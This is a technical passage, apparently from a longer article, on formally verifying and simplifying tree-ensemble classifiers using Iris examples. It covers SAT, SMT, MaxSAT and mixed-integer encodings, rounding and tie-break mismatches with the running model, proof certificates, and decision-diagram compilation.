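(*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ ≥ 2) ∨ (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + *V*₃ ≥ 2).

If either of the other classes has two votes, Setosa has at most one and loses. Otherwise, Setosa wins, either with at least two votes or on the tie-break when each class has one.

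The shorter constraint "Setosa has at most one vote" is not equivalent, because it is true in 24 boxes, whereas Setosa loses in only 21. The other three are the tied boxes in the table. One of them contains the flower with measurements 5.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 1.8, for which the three trees predict three different classes. A solver given the shorter constraint could return this flower as a counterexample even though the forest classifies it as Setosa.

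Izza and colleagues' worked example for this forest contains a different slip. The formula is meant to encode "not Setosa", but its constraint is *S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ ≥ 2, which is true when Setosa wins. The formula is therefore satisfiable when combined with the measurements of a Setosa flower. To show that the measurements guarantee the prediction, the combination must be unsatisfiable.

With two classes, counting the votes for one of them is enough. The class that wins ties needs at least half the votes, and the other needs more than half. For the class that wins ties, Izza and colleagues round *n*/2 down, where *n* is the number of trees. This is correct for the 100 trees in their experiments, but with three trees it would let one vote beat two, so *n*/2 should be rounded up when *n* is odd.

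Some methods do not break ties. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, assign an input to every class that shares the highest vote count, so the tied flower is Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica at once. A running program returns a single class, so anyone using these formulas to prove properties of the program must add its tie-breaking rule.

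### Counting in clause form

A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the counts must be translated into them. "At least two of *x*, *y* and *z*" becomes (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ (*x* ∨ *z*) ∧ (*y* ∨ *z*). In general, "at least *k* of *n*" needs one clause for every group of *n* − *k* + 1 variables, requiring at least one variable in the group to be true. "At least 51 of 100" therefore needs about 10²⁹ clauses of 50 variables each. Ji and Darwiche cite the general result that, without extra variables, clauses for a majority function take exponential space.

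Sorting networks avoid this growth. They are built from comparators, each of which takes two votes and outputs their OR, then their AND. If exactly one vote is true, the OR is true and the AND is false, so the comparator moves true votes to the front. A fixed arrangement of comparators sorts any list of votes, and output number *k* is true exactly when at least *k* votes are true. For three votes, three comparators are enough, and the second output is (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ ((*x* ∧ *y*) ∨ *z*), which is true when at least two votes are. The standard "odd-even" network sorts 128 votes, enough for 100 trees, with 1,471 comparators. Giving each comparator output its own variable keeps the clauses short. Izza and colleagues use cardinality networks, which are closely related.

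Ji and Darwiche point out that, with the extra variables, an input may belong to a class and still make the formula false if those variables have the wrong values. This does not affect satisfiability, because a solver can choose the right values, but the formula no longer describes the class in terms of the features alone. Ji and Darwiche therefore feed each tree's formula for a class directly into an odd-even network and keep the result as a circuit of ANDs and ORs over the features. They describe this as more demanding than encoding for a solver, but the circuits can then be converted into a form from which all explanations of a prediction can be derived.

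Izza and Marques-Silva use two comparisons instead of *K* − 1 to check whether any rival among *K* classes can beat the predicted class, because only the bounds *n* and *n* + 1 occur. They build one counting circuit for the rivals before the predicted class and one for those after it. Selector variables let the solver choose one rival from each group and connect its votes to that group's circuit. Only one rival has to win, so in one circuit, but not both, the solver may instead choose a dummy that always wins. For a dataset with 26 classes, the encoding needs two circuits instead of 25.

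### Adding scores in SMT

The leaves of boosted trees hold decimal scores, which an SMT solver can add directly. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, give each tree a numeric output variable and use another variable, *F*, for the total. In their small example, the first tree outputs 1 if attribute *A*₁ is below 5 and 2 otherwise. The second outputs 5 if a yes-or-no attribute *A*₂ is false. If *A*₂ is true, it outputs 3 when *A*₁ is below 3 and 4 otherwise. The solver checks whether *F* can exceed 5 when *A*₁ is below 2. The first tree then outputs 1 and the second either 3 or 5, so the solver makes *A*₂ false and reaches *F* = 6.

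Devos and colleagues also avoid repeating the conditions near the root. Instead of listing whole branches, they encode each internal node as a choice: either its condition is true and the left subtree's formula applies, or its condition is false and the right subtree's formula applies. The formula then grows with the number of nodes and not with the total length of the branches. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, uses nested if-then-else terms to the same effect. In this style, the first Virginica tree of the XGBoost model becomes:

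if petal length < 4.75 then −0.21869, else (if petal width < 1.7 then 0.08182, else 0.42282).

Kumar's model predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Its 100 trees of depth 5 have 2,380 leaves out of a possible 3,200, so the model is one sum with 2,380 leaf terms over four input features. The sum must also include the model's base score, a constant that XGBoost stores separately from the trees.

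With several classes, each class has its own sum. The formula for "not Setosa" is then true when the Versicolor or Virginica sum is greater than the Setosa sum, or equal to it if that class wins ties with Setosa. An SMT solver has built-in arithmetic, so it doesn't need interval names or ordering constraints.

### Maximizing a rival's lead

A SAT solver could handle decimal scores too, but the inequality between two weighted sums would first have to become clauses. Izza and colleagues warn that this can be computationally demanding, particularly because every pair of predicted class and rival needs its own inequality. They instead leave out the inequality, encode the trees as hard clauses, and use a MaxSAT solver to maximize the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If this maximum is negative, the rival can never win.

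Suppose we want to check that the XGBoost model classifies every flower with petal length below 2.45 as Setosa. Setosa scores 0.72284 for all of these flowers. Versicolor's best score is 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, for a flower with a narrow sepal and a narrow petal, so its largest lead over Setosa is −0.08159. Virginica always scores −0.41645, a lead of −1.13929. Both leads are negative, so the claim is true. The claim fails if it is extended to petal lengths up to 3. A flower with petal length 2.5, sepal width 2.5 and petal width 1.0 scores −0.41527 for Setosa and 0.64125 for Versicolor, which gives Versicolor a lead of 1.05652.

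MaxSAT solvers normally expect positive weights, but the predicted class's scores enter the objective with a minus sign. The fix is to put a positive weight on the opposite literal. Subtracting 0.72284 when a leaf is reached is the same as adding 0.72284 when it is not reached, and then subtracting 0.72284 in every case. For Virginica against Setosa, these constants add up to −1.13929. For a flower with petal length below 2.45, none of the positive weights are added, so the total is just this constant, which matches the lead above.

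Only the sign of the maximum lead matters, so the solver can stop before finding the exact maximum, as soon as it proves that the lead is always below zero or finds an input on which the lead is zero or more.

A maximum of exactly zero means a tie, which the rival may not win. In the majority-vote Iris forest, both rivals have a lead of zero over Setosa on the tied flower and Setosa still wins, even though Izza and colleagues state that a non-negative maximum means some input is classified as the rival. Counting zero as a defeat is safe for verification because it can cause a false alarm but never a false proof. An exact check has to apply the tie-break. A positive lead means the predicted class loses, although a third class may score higher than the rival and win.

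### Mixed-integer programming

An older alternative expresses the whole problem as linear inequalities over integer and real variables. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the ordering constraint *d* → *c* becomes *d* ≤ *c*. The variable for T1's Virginica leaf can be at most 1 − *a* and at most 1 − *c*, and the leaf variables of each tree must add up to 1. The scores are already linear sums, so they need no translation.

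Kumar credits Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) with pioneering this approach for tree ensembles. They used it to find optimal adversarial examples, which are inputs altered as little as possible to change the prediction. The method suits this task because a mixed-integer solver can directly minimize the distance from the original input.

Mixed-integer programming has done less well as a general replacement for logic solvers. Izza and colleagues tried CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, on their original SMT encoding and dropped it because the SMT solver Z3 was much faster. They attribute the difference to the large number of true/false variables that tree ensembles produce, and say that neural networks, which involve more continuous arithmetic, suit mixed-integer programming better. However, Kumar cites a framework by Varshney and colleagues that combines mixed-integer programming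 with SMT and handles ensembles of 800 trees.

### Turning one kind of ensemble into another

A tool built for one kind of ensemble can often be used on another kind if the ensemble is converted first. A majority-vote ensemble becomes a weighted-vote ensemble when each leaf assigns probability 1 to the class it votes for and 0 to the others. The trees keep their shape, so the size of the converted ensemble is proportional to that of the original.

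Izza and colleagues turn a majority vote into boosted trees by copying each tree once per class. In the Setosa copy, leaves that vote for Setosa score 1 and all others score 0. The Iris forest becomes nine trees. Some tests are then unnecessary. For example, the Setosa copy of T1 does not need the petal width test, because both outcomes score 0. Removing such tests leaves 17 across the nine trees, compared with seven in the original forest. A weighted vote converts in the same way, with the probabilities as scores.

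These conversions preserve the sums, so the predictions stay the same as long as the new model breaks ties in the same way. Checking a minimal explanation is hard for majority-vote forests, and these take little computation to convert into the other two kinds, so checking is at least as hard for those. Izza and colleagues give no conversion in the other direction, from decimal scores to single votes.

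### How large the formulas become

The table shows a selection of the sizes Izza and colleagues report for their SAT encoding of majority-vote forests of 100 trees. The row for "letter", a dataset of printed letters, comes from Izza and Marques-Silva.

| Dataset | Classes | Maximum depth | Nodes | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 2 | 3 | 920 | 2,922 | 4,710 |
| xd6 | 2 | 6 | 8,288 | 2,922 | 8,394 |
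| magic | 2 | 6 | 9,840 | 29,530 | 66,776 |
| Iris | 3 | 6 | 1,446 | 16,346 | 25,603 |
| vowel | 11 | 6 | 10,176 | 44,523 | 88,696 |
| letter | 26 | 8 | 44,304 | 28,991 | 68,148 |

The artificial datasets threeOf9 and xd6 both have nine yes-or-no features and two classes, so comparing them isolates the effect of tree size. The xd6 forest has 3,684 more leaves and 3,684 more clauses, one for each extra leaf. Both encodings have the same number of variables, because larger trees over the same nine features add no new thresholds. In both forests, about 4,200 clauses remain after subtracting one per leaf, and most of these presumably count the votes.

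Numeric features make the encoding much larger. The magic forest, trained on telescope measurements, has only about a fifth more nodes than the xd6 forest but ten times as many variables, since its ten numeric features have many different thresholds. Extra classes also add to the size, as the small Iris forest shows. The letter forest has more than four times as many nodes as the vowel forest but needs fewer clauses. The letter forest's features are whole numbers from 0 to 15, so many of its nodes repeat the same thresholds.

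Each extra level in a tree can double the number of leaves. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 branches with six conditions each, and a full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 branches with ten each. Izza and colleagues put the limit of their encoding at a depth of about 8 to 10, whichever solver is used. That limit is rough, since the letter forest has depth 8 and Izza and Marques-Silva's solver explained its predictions in under two seconds on average. Even at depth 10, 100 full trees have only 102,400 branches, and solvers can read formulas far longer than that, so the search is probably a greater obstacle than the formula's length.

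In Devos and colleagues' example of ten trees with 64 leaves each, the encoding has only 640 leaves, but there are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Deciding whether the sum of an ensemble's outputs can be positive is NP-complete.

### Matching the encoding to the ensemble

Majority-vote forests suit a SAT solver because every vote has weight 1, so the encoding only has to count votes. Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an SMT encoding for these forests, which performed about as well as earlier SMT encodings of boosted trees. They report very significant gains from using a purely propositional encoding instead. However, few people train majority-vote forests today, and to test their method, Izza and Marques-Silva had to change scikit-learn's code so that its forests voted by majority.

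Scikit-learn's forests and boosted trees have decimal weights and are encoded using either MaxSAT or SMT. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, MaxSAT usually explained predictions faster, especially with many classes, but SMT was about as fast on small two-class models.

SMT is the more natural choice when the question involves numbers, such as whether a predicted house price can exceed a limit. It is also the only one of these encodings that directly accepts conditions such as "petal length × petal width ≤ 2", which the tool Silas allows. Such a condition does not divide either feature into intervals, because two flowers with the same petal length can fall on different sides of it depending on their petal widths. A SAT or MaxSAT encoding therefore has no boxes to use.

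## Testing that the formula matches the running model

A formula can agree with a program on all the available data and still describe a different model. For example, if the formula encodes the Iris forest with a majority vote but the running program is a scikit-learn forest, which averages the trees' probabilities, the two disagree in three of the 32 boxes. In these boxes the majority vote is a tie, which the formula resolves to Setosa. The program predicts Versicolor, because the trees' probabilities add up to 1.07 or 1.05 for Versicolor and 1.00 for Setosa.

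None of the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset falls in the three boxes, so testing on the whole dataset doesn't reveal the error. Yet a solver using this formula would wrongly certify that the program never predicts Versicolor for a flower with a short, wide sepal and a petal longer than 4.75 cm. To prevent this, the translator has to take the voting rule from the program's code or documentation, and the test has to include inputs on which the trees disagree.

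Several other differences also appear only on particular inputs:

| Difference | How it shows | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| "<" in place of "≤" | outputs differ only when a value equals a threshold | copy the sign from the library and test values equal to the thresholds |
| Wrong tie-break | outputs differ only when the leading classes tie | encode the program's class order and test tied inputs |
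| Wrong side for missing values | outputs differ, or the program stops with an error, only when a value is missing | add "missing" as a test value for each feature |
| No base score in a boosted model | a class's score is always off by the same amount | compare scores as well as predicted classes |

The test should compare scores as well as predictions, because omitting the base score may leave most predictions unchanged. Some boosted models transform the final sum, for example into a probability, as the scikit-learn guide explains. The test must therefore compare the formula and the program at the same stage, either before or after this transformation.

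### Rounded inputs and thresholds

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about seven significant digits, and a 64-bit number to about 16. Scikit-learn's trees convert every input to 32 bits but store thresholds in 64 bits.

This affects the root of T1, which a diagram shows as "sepal length ≤ 5.55". If scikit-learn placed this threshold halfway between the training values 5.5 and 5.6, the stored number is about 5.549999952, because the 32-bit version of 5.6 is slightly less than 5.6. A sepal length of 5.55 becomes about 5.550000191 in 32 bits, which is above the threshold, so a flower with that length takes the "no" branch, although the diagram's condition sends it to "yes". For a flower with measurements 5.55, 3.0, 4.0 and 1.8, a weighted-vote formula with the threshold 5.55 gives Versicolor, while the program predicts Virginica.

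To fix this, the threshold should be rounded down to the largest 32-bit number that does not exceed it, which keeps every 32-bit input on the same side as before. The standard rounding rule fails here because the stored number lies exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers and the rule moves it up to 5.550000191, which puts the flower back on the "yes" side.

XGBoost stores both inputs and thresholds as 32-bit numbers, so an input of 2.45 equals a threshold of 2.45. But rounding can also make nearby inputs equal to the threshold. A petal length of 2.44999999 is below 2.45, so a formula over real numbers gives Setosa. XGBoost rounds both values to the same 32-bit number, so the less-than test fails and it predicts Versicolor.

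Both faults appear only for inputs very close to a threshold, which random tests almost never include. To prevent them, the translator should read thresholds from the model file at full precision, and tests and counterexamples should use only values that the program can store exactly.

### Rounding in the sum

The order of addition can change a floating-point total. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.6, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6. If two classes receive these scores, the running model gives the first class a tiny lead, but a solver that uses exact arithmetic gets a tie and may break it in favour of the other class.

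One remedy is to make the verifier repeat the program's arithmetic. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, do this in their tool VoTE, which goes through an ensemble's feasible path combinations. To match scikit-learn and CatBoost, another library for boosted trees, they made VoTE use 32-bit numbers, add the outputs of all the trees and, for a random forest, divide the sum by the number of trees. They warn that other libraries may use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output before adding, and that the verifier must then do the same. However, a 32-bit copy of a threshold does not always match the 64-bit threshold in current scikit-learn, as the example of 5.55 shows.

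The other remedy is to prove that the predicted class leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. Each 32-bit addition has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If each class has 100 trees with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the error in its total is at most about 0.0003, whatever the order of addition. The lead is the difference between two totals, so a proven lead of more than 0.0006 is safe. The earlier proof about the boosted Iris model is also safe, since Setosa led by at least 0.08159 and each total has only two scores.

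### Faults before the first tree

According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the library's trees do not support categorical variables, so another step has to convert categories into numbers. The formula usually describes only what happens after this step. Suppose the training code represents the car colours red, blue and white by 0, 1 and 2, but the deployed code numbers them alphabetically, making blue 0 and red 1. The program then treats every red car as blue. A test that feeds the same numbers to the formula and the trees does not detect this error.

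Categories that did not occur in training can cause a different fault. With one-hot encoding, some programs represent an unknown colour by setting every colour variable to 0. A formula that requires exactly one of these variables to be 1 does not cover cars of unknown colour. Tests should start from raw records, including some with unknown categories, and pass them through the whole deployed program. Storing the conversion step with the model also keeps the two consistent.

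### A test that covers every input

Scikit-learn and XGBoost can both report which leaf an input reaches in each tree, so a tester can check the trees first and then the vote.

For the trees, two runs per leaf are enough. In the formula, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, possibly unbounded in some features. The first run uses the lowest permitted value of every feature in that box, and the second uses the highest. For T1's leaf for short, narrow sepals, with every measurement limited to 0–10 cm, the two inputs are the flowers (0, 0, 0, 0) and (5.55, 2.75, 10, 10). If both reach the corresponding leaf in the program, so does every flower between them, because the inputs that reach the program's leaf also form a box, and a box that contains both flowers contains everything between them. In the rounding example, the second flower would reach a different leaf and expose the fault.

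The Iris forest has ten leaves, so this part takes 20 runs. After that, testing one flower from each box is enough to check that the formula combines the leaves correctly. The 32 flowers can be all combinations of sepal lengths 5 and 6, sepal widths 2.5 and 3, petal lengths 4 and 5, and petal widths 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0. When the formula uses majority vote and the program uses averaging, this test finds all three disagreements.

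If all 52 runs agree, the formula matches the program for every flower in the permitted range that has no missing values. If the program accepts missing values, "missing" becomes another case for each feature, and the number of combinations rises from 32 to 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135. The argument requires every node to compare a single feature with a threshold, so it does not apply to conditions such as "petal length × petal width ≤ 2".

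In larger models, the trees can still be tested exhaustively. The magic forest has 9,840 nodes, of which 4,970 are leaves, so two runs per leaf, or 9,940 in total, cover all its trees. The vote has too many combinations to test completely, but one can sample boxes at random. If a fault affects three boxes in 32, 30 random draws have about a 5% chance of missing it. Rarer faults need a more deliberate search, for example using the solver to find inputs on which two classes tie and then running the program on them. If the program does not report which leaves it reaches, the next best test is to run it on values at each threshold and just either side of it.

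Every counterexample the solver finds should also be run on the real program. If the program does not show the violation, either the formula is wrong or the input changed when it was rounded. This check cannot reveal a violation that the formula wrongly excludes, so the other tests are still needed.

### Errors in a formal explainer

Tools that use logical reasoning to explain predictions can have the same mismatches. PyXAI, a Python library for tree models by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, computes abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction, and contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction if their values vary.

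A solver can check an abductive explanation in one call by fixing the values in the explanation and searching for an input with a different prediction. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied this check to explanations from heuristic tools such as Anchor and found that most of them did not hold for every possible input.

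*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2025) reported that some of PyXAI's explanations were incorrect and others were redundant, meaning not minimal. All four researchers have also helped develop competing explanation tools. Izza and colleagues left PyXAI out of their own experiments because of these findings, so those experiments do not show how PyXAI compares with other tools.

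PyXAI's developers replied on the project's website, in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They acknowledge that PyXAI handled ties incorrectly in two-class random forests, which made some explanations wrong, and say that they have fixed this. They add that such cases seem infrequent and would probably be rarer with more trees. (With two classes, a tie is possible only if the number of trees is even.)

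The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds its explanations from the model's split conditions, while the critics build theirs from the input's feature values. In the developers' example, a model gives a positive answer if *A* > 5 and either *A* ≤ 30 or *B* is false. The input has *A* = 25 and *B* false. *A* = 25 alone guarantees the positive answer, so under the critics' definition any explanation that also mentions *B* is redundant. But among explanations built from split conditions, "*A* > 5 and *B* is false" is minimal, because neither condition is enough without the other. This explanation also covers inputs with *A* above 30.

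This argument can account for redundant explanations but not for incorrect ones, because if a set of conditions guarantees a prediction, the feature values that make those conditions true guarantee it as well. The developers address the incorrect contrastive explanations separately, saying that the published examples do not occur when PyXAI uses its "domain theory", the constraints that connect related conditions, like the ordering constraints in the Iris encoding.

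Checking against the underlying model can settle many of these disputes. As PyXAI's own website notes, an explanation is incorrect if two inputs share it but receive different predictions. Running the model on both inputs shows whether their predictions differ, without relying on either group's solver. The critics' work needs such checks too, since the vote constraint in Izza and colleagues' Iris example is the wrong way round.

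### Proof certificates

Solvers are complex programs and may contain bugs. A wrong counterexample is easy to detect by running the model on it, but the answer "unsatisfiable" comes with no input to test. Many SAT solvers can therefore write a proof certificate, a list of clauses ending in a contradiction, in which each clause follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A separate, much smaller program can check every step.

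An earlier example claimed that the majority-vote forest classifies every flower with petal width at most 0.75 as Setosa. In any counterexample, *d* is true and T2 and T3 do not both vote for Setosa, which gives the clauses *d* and ¬*S*₂ ∨ ¬*S*₃. The trees contribute ¬*d* ∨ *S*₂ and ¬*d* ∨ *S*₃. The certificate can consist of deriving *S*₂, then *S*₃, and then a contradiction from these four clauses. Some SMT solvers also produce proofs, but those proofs are harder to check because they must justify the arithmetic too.

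A certificate proves that the clauses contradict each other, whether or not they describe the model correctly. For example, joining a tree's branches with the wrong connective produces a formula that is always false, which has a valid certificate for every property. A simple safeguard is to run the solver on the model's formula without the property, once with the output fixed to each class that the program is known to predict. Each run should find a solution.

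The certificate also does not check preprocessing, rounding, or whether the formal property expresses what the user meant. If someone retrains the model, the certificate remains valid only for the old version. Storing a cryptographic hash of the model file with the certificate makes such a change easy to detect.

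## Simplifying without changing any prediction

A formula that matches the running model is usually longer than necessary. Branches test the same feature repeatedly, trees duplicate one another's conditions, and many combinations of one branch per tree have contradictory conditions. Removing this redundancy reduces how much a solver must search and a person must read. Proofs about the shorter formula still apply to the model if the two are equivalent, but how much can be removed depends on which of the model's outputs must stay the same.

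### Three grades of equivalence

The strictest form of simplification preserves the output of every tree on every input. A weaker form can change individual trees' outputs but preserves each class's total score. The weakest preserves only the predicted class.

Merging the two Setosa trees of the boosted Iris model into one leaves every total unchanged. Doubling every score in the model does change the totals, but the model still predicts the same class for every input.

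The predicted class is enough to prove that a model never recommends a recalled car. The totals are necessary if a bank refers every applicant with a predicted risk between 40% and 60% to a human, or if a proof relies on the size of the winning class's lead to rule out rounding errors.

| Simplification | Each tree's output | Total per class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the conditions within a rule | same | same | same |
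| Merging sibling leaves with identical contents | same | same | same |
| Dropping infeasible path combinations | same | same | same |
| Adding all trees into one diagram of vote totals | lost | same | same |
| Building one tree or diagram that outputs only the class | lost | lost | same |
| Removing trees and reweighting the rest | lost | lost | same |

Agreement on a dataset is weaker than any of the three grades. In *Minimal Rules from Decision Forests*, Pagliarini, Paradiso and colleagues look for the shortest formula for a class that agrees with the forest on its training data. For Setosa, "petal width ≤ 0.75" agrees with the majority-vote Iris forest on all 150 flowers in the dataset. But the forest also classifies a flower with measurements 5.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 1.8 cm as Setosa, and its petal width of 1.8 cm does not satisfy the formula.

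### One condition per feature

Zhang and colleagues prove that the "if" part of any rule can be reduced to at most one condition per feature, if an interval or a set of values counts as one condition. The proof replaces two conditions on the same feature with one:

- Two upper bounds, *x* ≤ *s* and *x* ≤ *t*, become *x* ≤ min(*s*, *t*).
- Two lower bounds, *x* > *s* and *x* > *t*, become *x* > max(*s*, *t*).
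- A lower bound *x* > *s* and an upper bound *x* ≤ *t* become the interval *s* < *x* ≤ *t* if *s* < *t*. Otherwise no value satisfies both. Within a single tree this should not happen, because no training example could reach such a leaf.
- Two sets of permitted categories become their intersection. If a condition is negated, its complement takes its place first.

Each replacement holds for exactly the same inputs as the conditions it replaces. An interval is a lower and an upper bound, so the same cases cover any further conditions on that feature. Repeating the step leaves one condition per feature.

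In the Iris forest, only T3 has conditions that can be merged. Its Versicolor rule requires a petal width above 0.75 and at most 1.65, and these two conditions become one interval. Its Virginica rule requires a width above 0.75 and above 1.65, so the first condition is redundant. These two changes reduce the forest's ten rules from 18 conditions to 16.

Deeper trees benefit more from merging. In a forest trained on a diabetes dataset with eight features, Zhang and colleagues found that merging alone removed about 20% of the 65,247 conditions. Another of their forests for the same data has 11,106 rules with 102,584 conditions, an average of 9.2 per rule. Merging leaves at most eight conditions per rule, one per feature, so it must remove at least 13% of them.

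The lemma requires every condition to concern a single feature, so it cannot merge "petal length × petal width ≤ 2" with a bound on petal length. Zhang and colleagues' other simplification steps discard conditions and rules, which can change predictions.

### Leaves with the same output

If both sides of a test lead to leaves with the same output, a single leaf can replace the test. Applying this rule from the bottom of the tree upwards also handles cases where one merge makes another possible.

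Training often produces sibling leaves with the same majority class, because a split can separate the classes better even when both sides keep the same majority. Suppose one leaf holds 9 Versicolor flowers and no Virginica, and its sibling holds 5 Versicolor and 4 Virginica. Both leaves predict Versicolor, so merging them doesn't change the result of a majority vote. In a weighted vote, the first leaf contributes 1.00 to Versicolor and the second 0.56, so merging them would change the totals and could change the prediction.

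Knowing something about the input makes more tests redundant. *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on turning an ensemble into a single graph, simplifies each tree for the region of inputs under consideration. For flowers with petal width above 1.65, for example, T1 loses its petal width test and T3 becomes a single Virginica leaf.

### Combinations that no input can follow

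Only 17 of the Iris forest's 36 path combinations are feasible. T2 and T3 have the same root condition, so four of their nine pairs of paths are contradictory. The other five pairs, combined with T1's four paths, make 20 combinations. Three of these are infeasible because their petal width thresholds conflict.

The table shows the majority-vote winner for all 20 combinations of branches. Each row is a branch of T1, and each column is a pair of branches from T2 and T3.

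| Branch of T1 | Petal width ≤ 0.75 | Width 0.75–1.65, length ≤ 4.75 | Width 0.75–1.65, length > 4.75 | Width > 1.65, length ≤ 4.75 | Width > 1.65, length > 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, narrow sepal | Setosa | Versicolor | Versicolor | Versicolor | Virginica |
| Short, wide sepal | Setosa | Versicolor | Setosa (tie) | Setosa (tie) | Virginica |
| Long sepal, petal width ≤ 1.55 | Setosa | Versicolor | Versicolor | infeasible | infeasible |
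| Long sepal, petal width > 1.55 | infeasible | Versicolor | Virginica | Virginica | Virginica |

The merging lemma also provides a test for feasibility. A combination of branches is infeasible exactly when merging their conditions feature by feature leaves some feature with no permitted value. If all features are numeric, comparing the branches two at a time is enough, because a finite set of intervals has a common point whenever every two of them overlap. This shortcut can fail for categorical features. For example, the sets {red, blue}, {blue, white} and {red, white} overlap in pairs but have no colour common to all three.

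The exact condition for Setosa follows from the table. Setosa always wins when petal width is at most 0.75. For all other flowers, it can get only T1's vote, which wins only in a three-way tie. T1 must then output Setosa, so the sepal is at most 5.55 cm long and more than 2.75 cm wide. T2 and T3 must output Versicolor and Virginica in either order, which happens when exactly one of "petal length ≤ 4.75" and "petal width ≤ 1.65" is true. With the letters used before and ⊕ for "exactly one of", the forest predicts Setosa if and only if

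*d* ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ (*e* ⊕ *f*)).

The first part covers eight boxes and the second adds three, giving the 11 counted earlier. Scikit-learn's weighted vote assigns those three boxes to Versicolor, so the condition for Setosa is just *d*.

### Adding the trees into one decision diagram

With more trees, listing the combinations soon becomes impractical. A decision diagram can represent them more compactly. Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Forest GUMP*, present a web tool that turns a random forest into a single algebraic decision diagram, using a method developed by Gossen and Steffen:

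1. Replace the class at each leaf with a list of votes, such as (1, 0, 0) for Setosa.
2. Add the trees one at a time. The combined diagram tests the conditions in a fixed order, and its end nodes hold the summed votes.
3. After each addition, remove infeasible paths. The program follows each path from the root and skips any test whose result is already implied by the earlier ones.
4. After the last tree, replace each list of votes with the winning class and merge nodes that have become identical.

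Step 4 has to come last because the winners in two halves of a forest do not determine the overall winner. If Setosa wins one half and Versicolor the other, either may win overall.

For the Iris forest, with the conditions in the order *d*, *e*, *f*, *a*, *b*, *c*, the sizes are as follows (here with infeasible paths removed once, after all the additions):

| Stage | Test nodes | End nodes | Total |
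|---|---|---|---|
| Votes added | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Infeasible paths removed | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Votes replaced by classes | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Three votes can be divided among three classes in ten ways, but no flower gets two votes for Setosa and one for Virginica, so one end node disappears. The 24-node diagram has 17 paths, one for each feasible combination. The final diagram has 11 nodes, compared with 17 in the original three trees.

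Murtovi and colleagues' three-tree Iris forest starts with 39 nodes. Adding the trees' votes in one diagram gives 83 nodes, removing infeasible paths reduces this to 43, and keeping only the majority vote reduces it to 18. Their forest of 20 Iris trees has 284 nodes and becomes a diagram with 310. The diagram is slightly larger, but classifying a flower now means following one path of at most 19 tests instead of one path in each of 20 trees. Retraining with different random seeds gave diagrams of 138 to 519 nodes, and the larger ones did not necessarily predict better.

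If only one class matters, the diagram can end in true for that class and false for the others. Tests that only separate the other classes from each other then disappear. For Setosa, the Iris diagram needs six tests and never uses *c*.

### Equivalent diagrams that look different

Even with a fixed order, equivalent formulas can have different diagrams when the variables stand for related thresholds. Skipping step 3 for the Iris forest gives a final diagram with only ten nodes. It has a single node for *a*, which flowers can reach whether or not their petal width exceeds 1.65. If the sepal is long, the next test is "petal width ≤ 1.55", which is redundant for flowers whose petal width is already known to exceed 1.65. Letting those flowers skip the test requires a second node for *a*, for a total of 11. Murtovi and colleagues write that their diagrams are guaranteed to be minimal, but this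 cannot mean that they have the fewest nodes. Murtovi acknowledges in his thesis that removing infeasible paths sometimes adds nodes, although it shortens the paths on average.

Forest GUMP checks whether two forests are equivalent by combining their diagrams into one that ends in true where the predicted classes agree and false where they differ. It then removes the infeasible paths. The forests are equivalent exactly when only true remains. Otherwise, any remaining path to false describes inputs on which they disagree.

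### Building the diagram without the intermediate totals

The diagram of vote totals can be much larger than the final diagram of classes. In one of the 19 forests that Murtovi tested, it was 141 times larger. His faster method avoids building the larger diagram. It follows a branch of the first tree to a leaf, records the vote, and continues from the root of the next tree. Along the way, it keeps track of the conditions so far and skips any branch they rule out. After the last tree, it creates an end node with the winning class, then goes back to explore the remaining branches. It uses a lookup table to store identical parts only once.

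The search can stop early when the remaining trees cannot change the winner. The simplest check is whether the leading class is ahead by more votes than there are trees left. A more precise check finds which classes each remaining tree can still output. Suppose the search starts with T2 and follows the branch for petal width up to 0.75. Setosa then has one vote, and T3 can now output only Setosa, so the result is certain after one tree. Murtovi also tests stopping rules that estimate the winner from training data, but these can change predictions.

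The new method was about 20 times faster on average than the best exact version of the older one and produced diagrams of about the same size. For one forest, the time fell from 18 minutes to 21 seconds. The table shows six of the 19 forests, whose trees all have a maximum depth of 4.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in forest | Distinct conditions | Nodes in diagram | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
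| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 1,364 | 9 | 3 | 0.006 |
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,904 | 9 | 65 | 0.015 |
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1,200 | 94 | 1,734 | 0.054 |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,998 | 614 | 46,417 | 0.58 |
| phoneme | 5 | 100 | 2,836 | 957 | 954,830 | 12.3 |
| twonorm | 29 | 15 | 465 | 225 | 11,170,913 | 170.1 |

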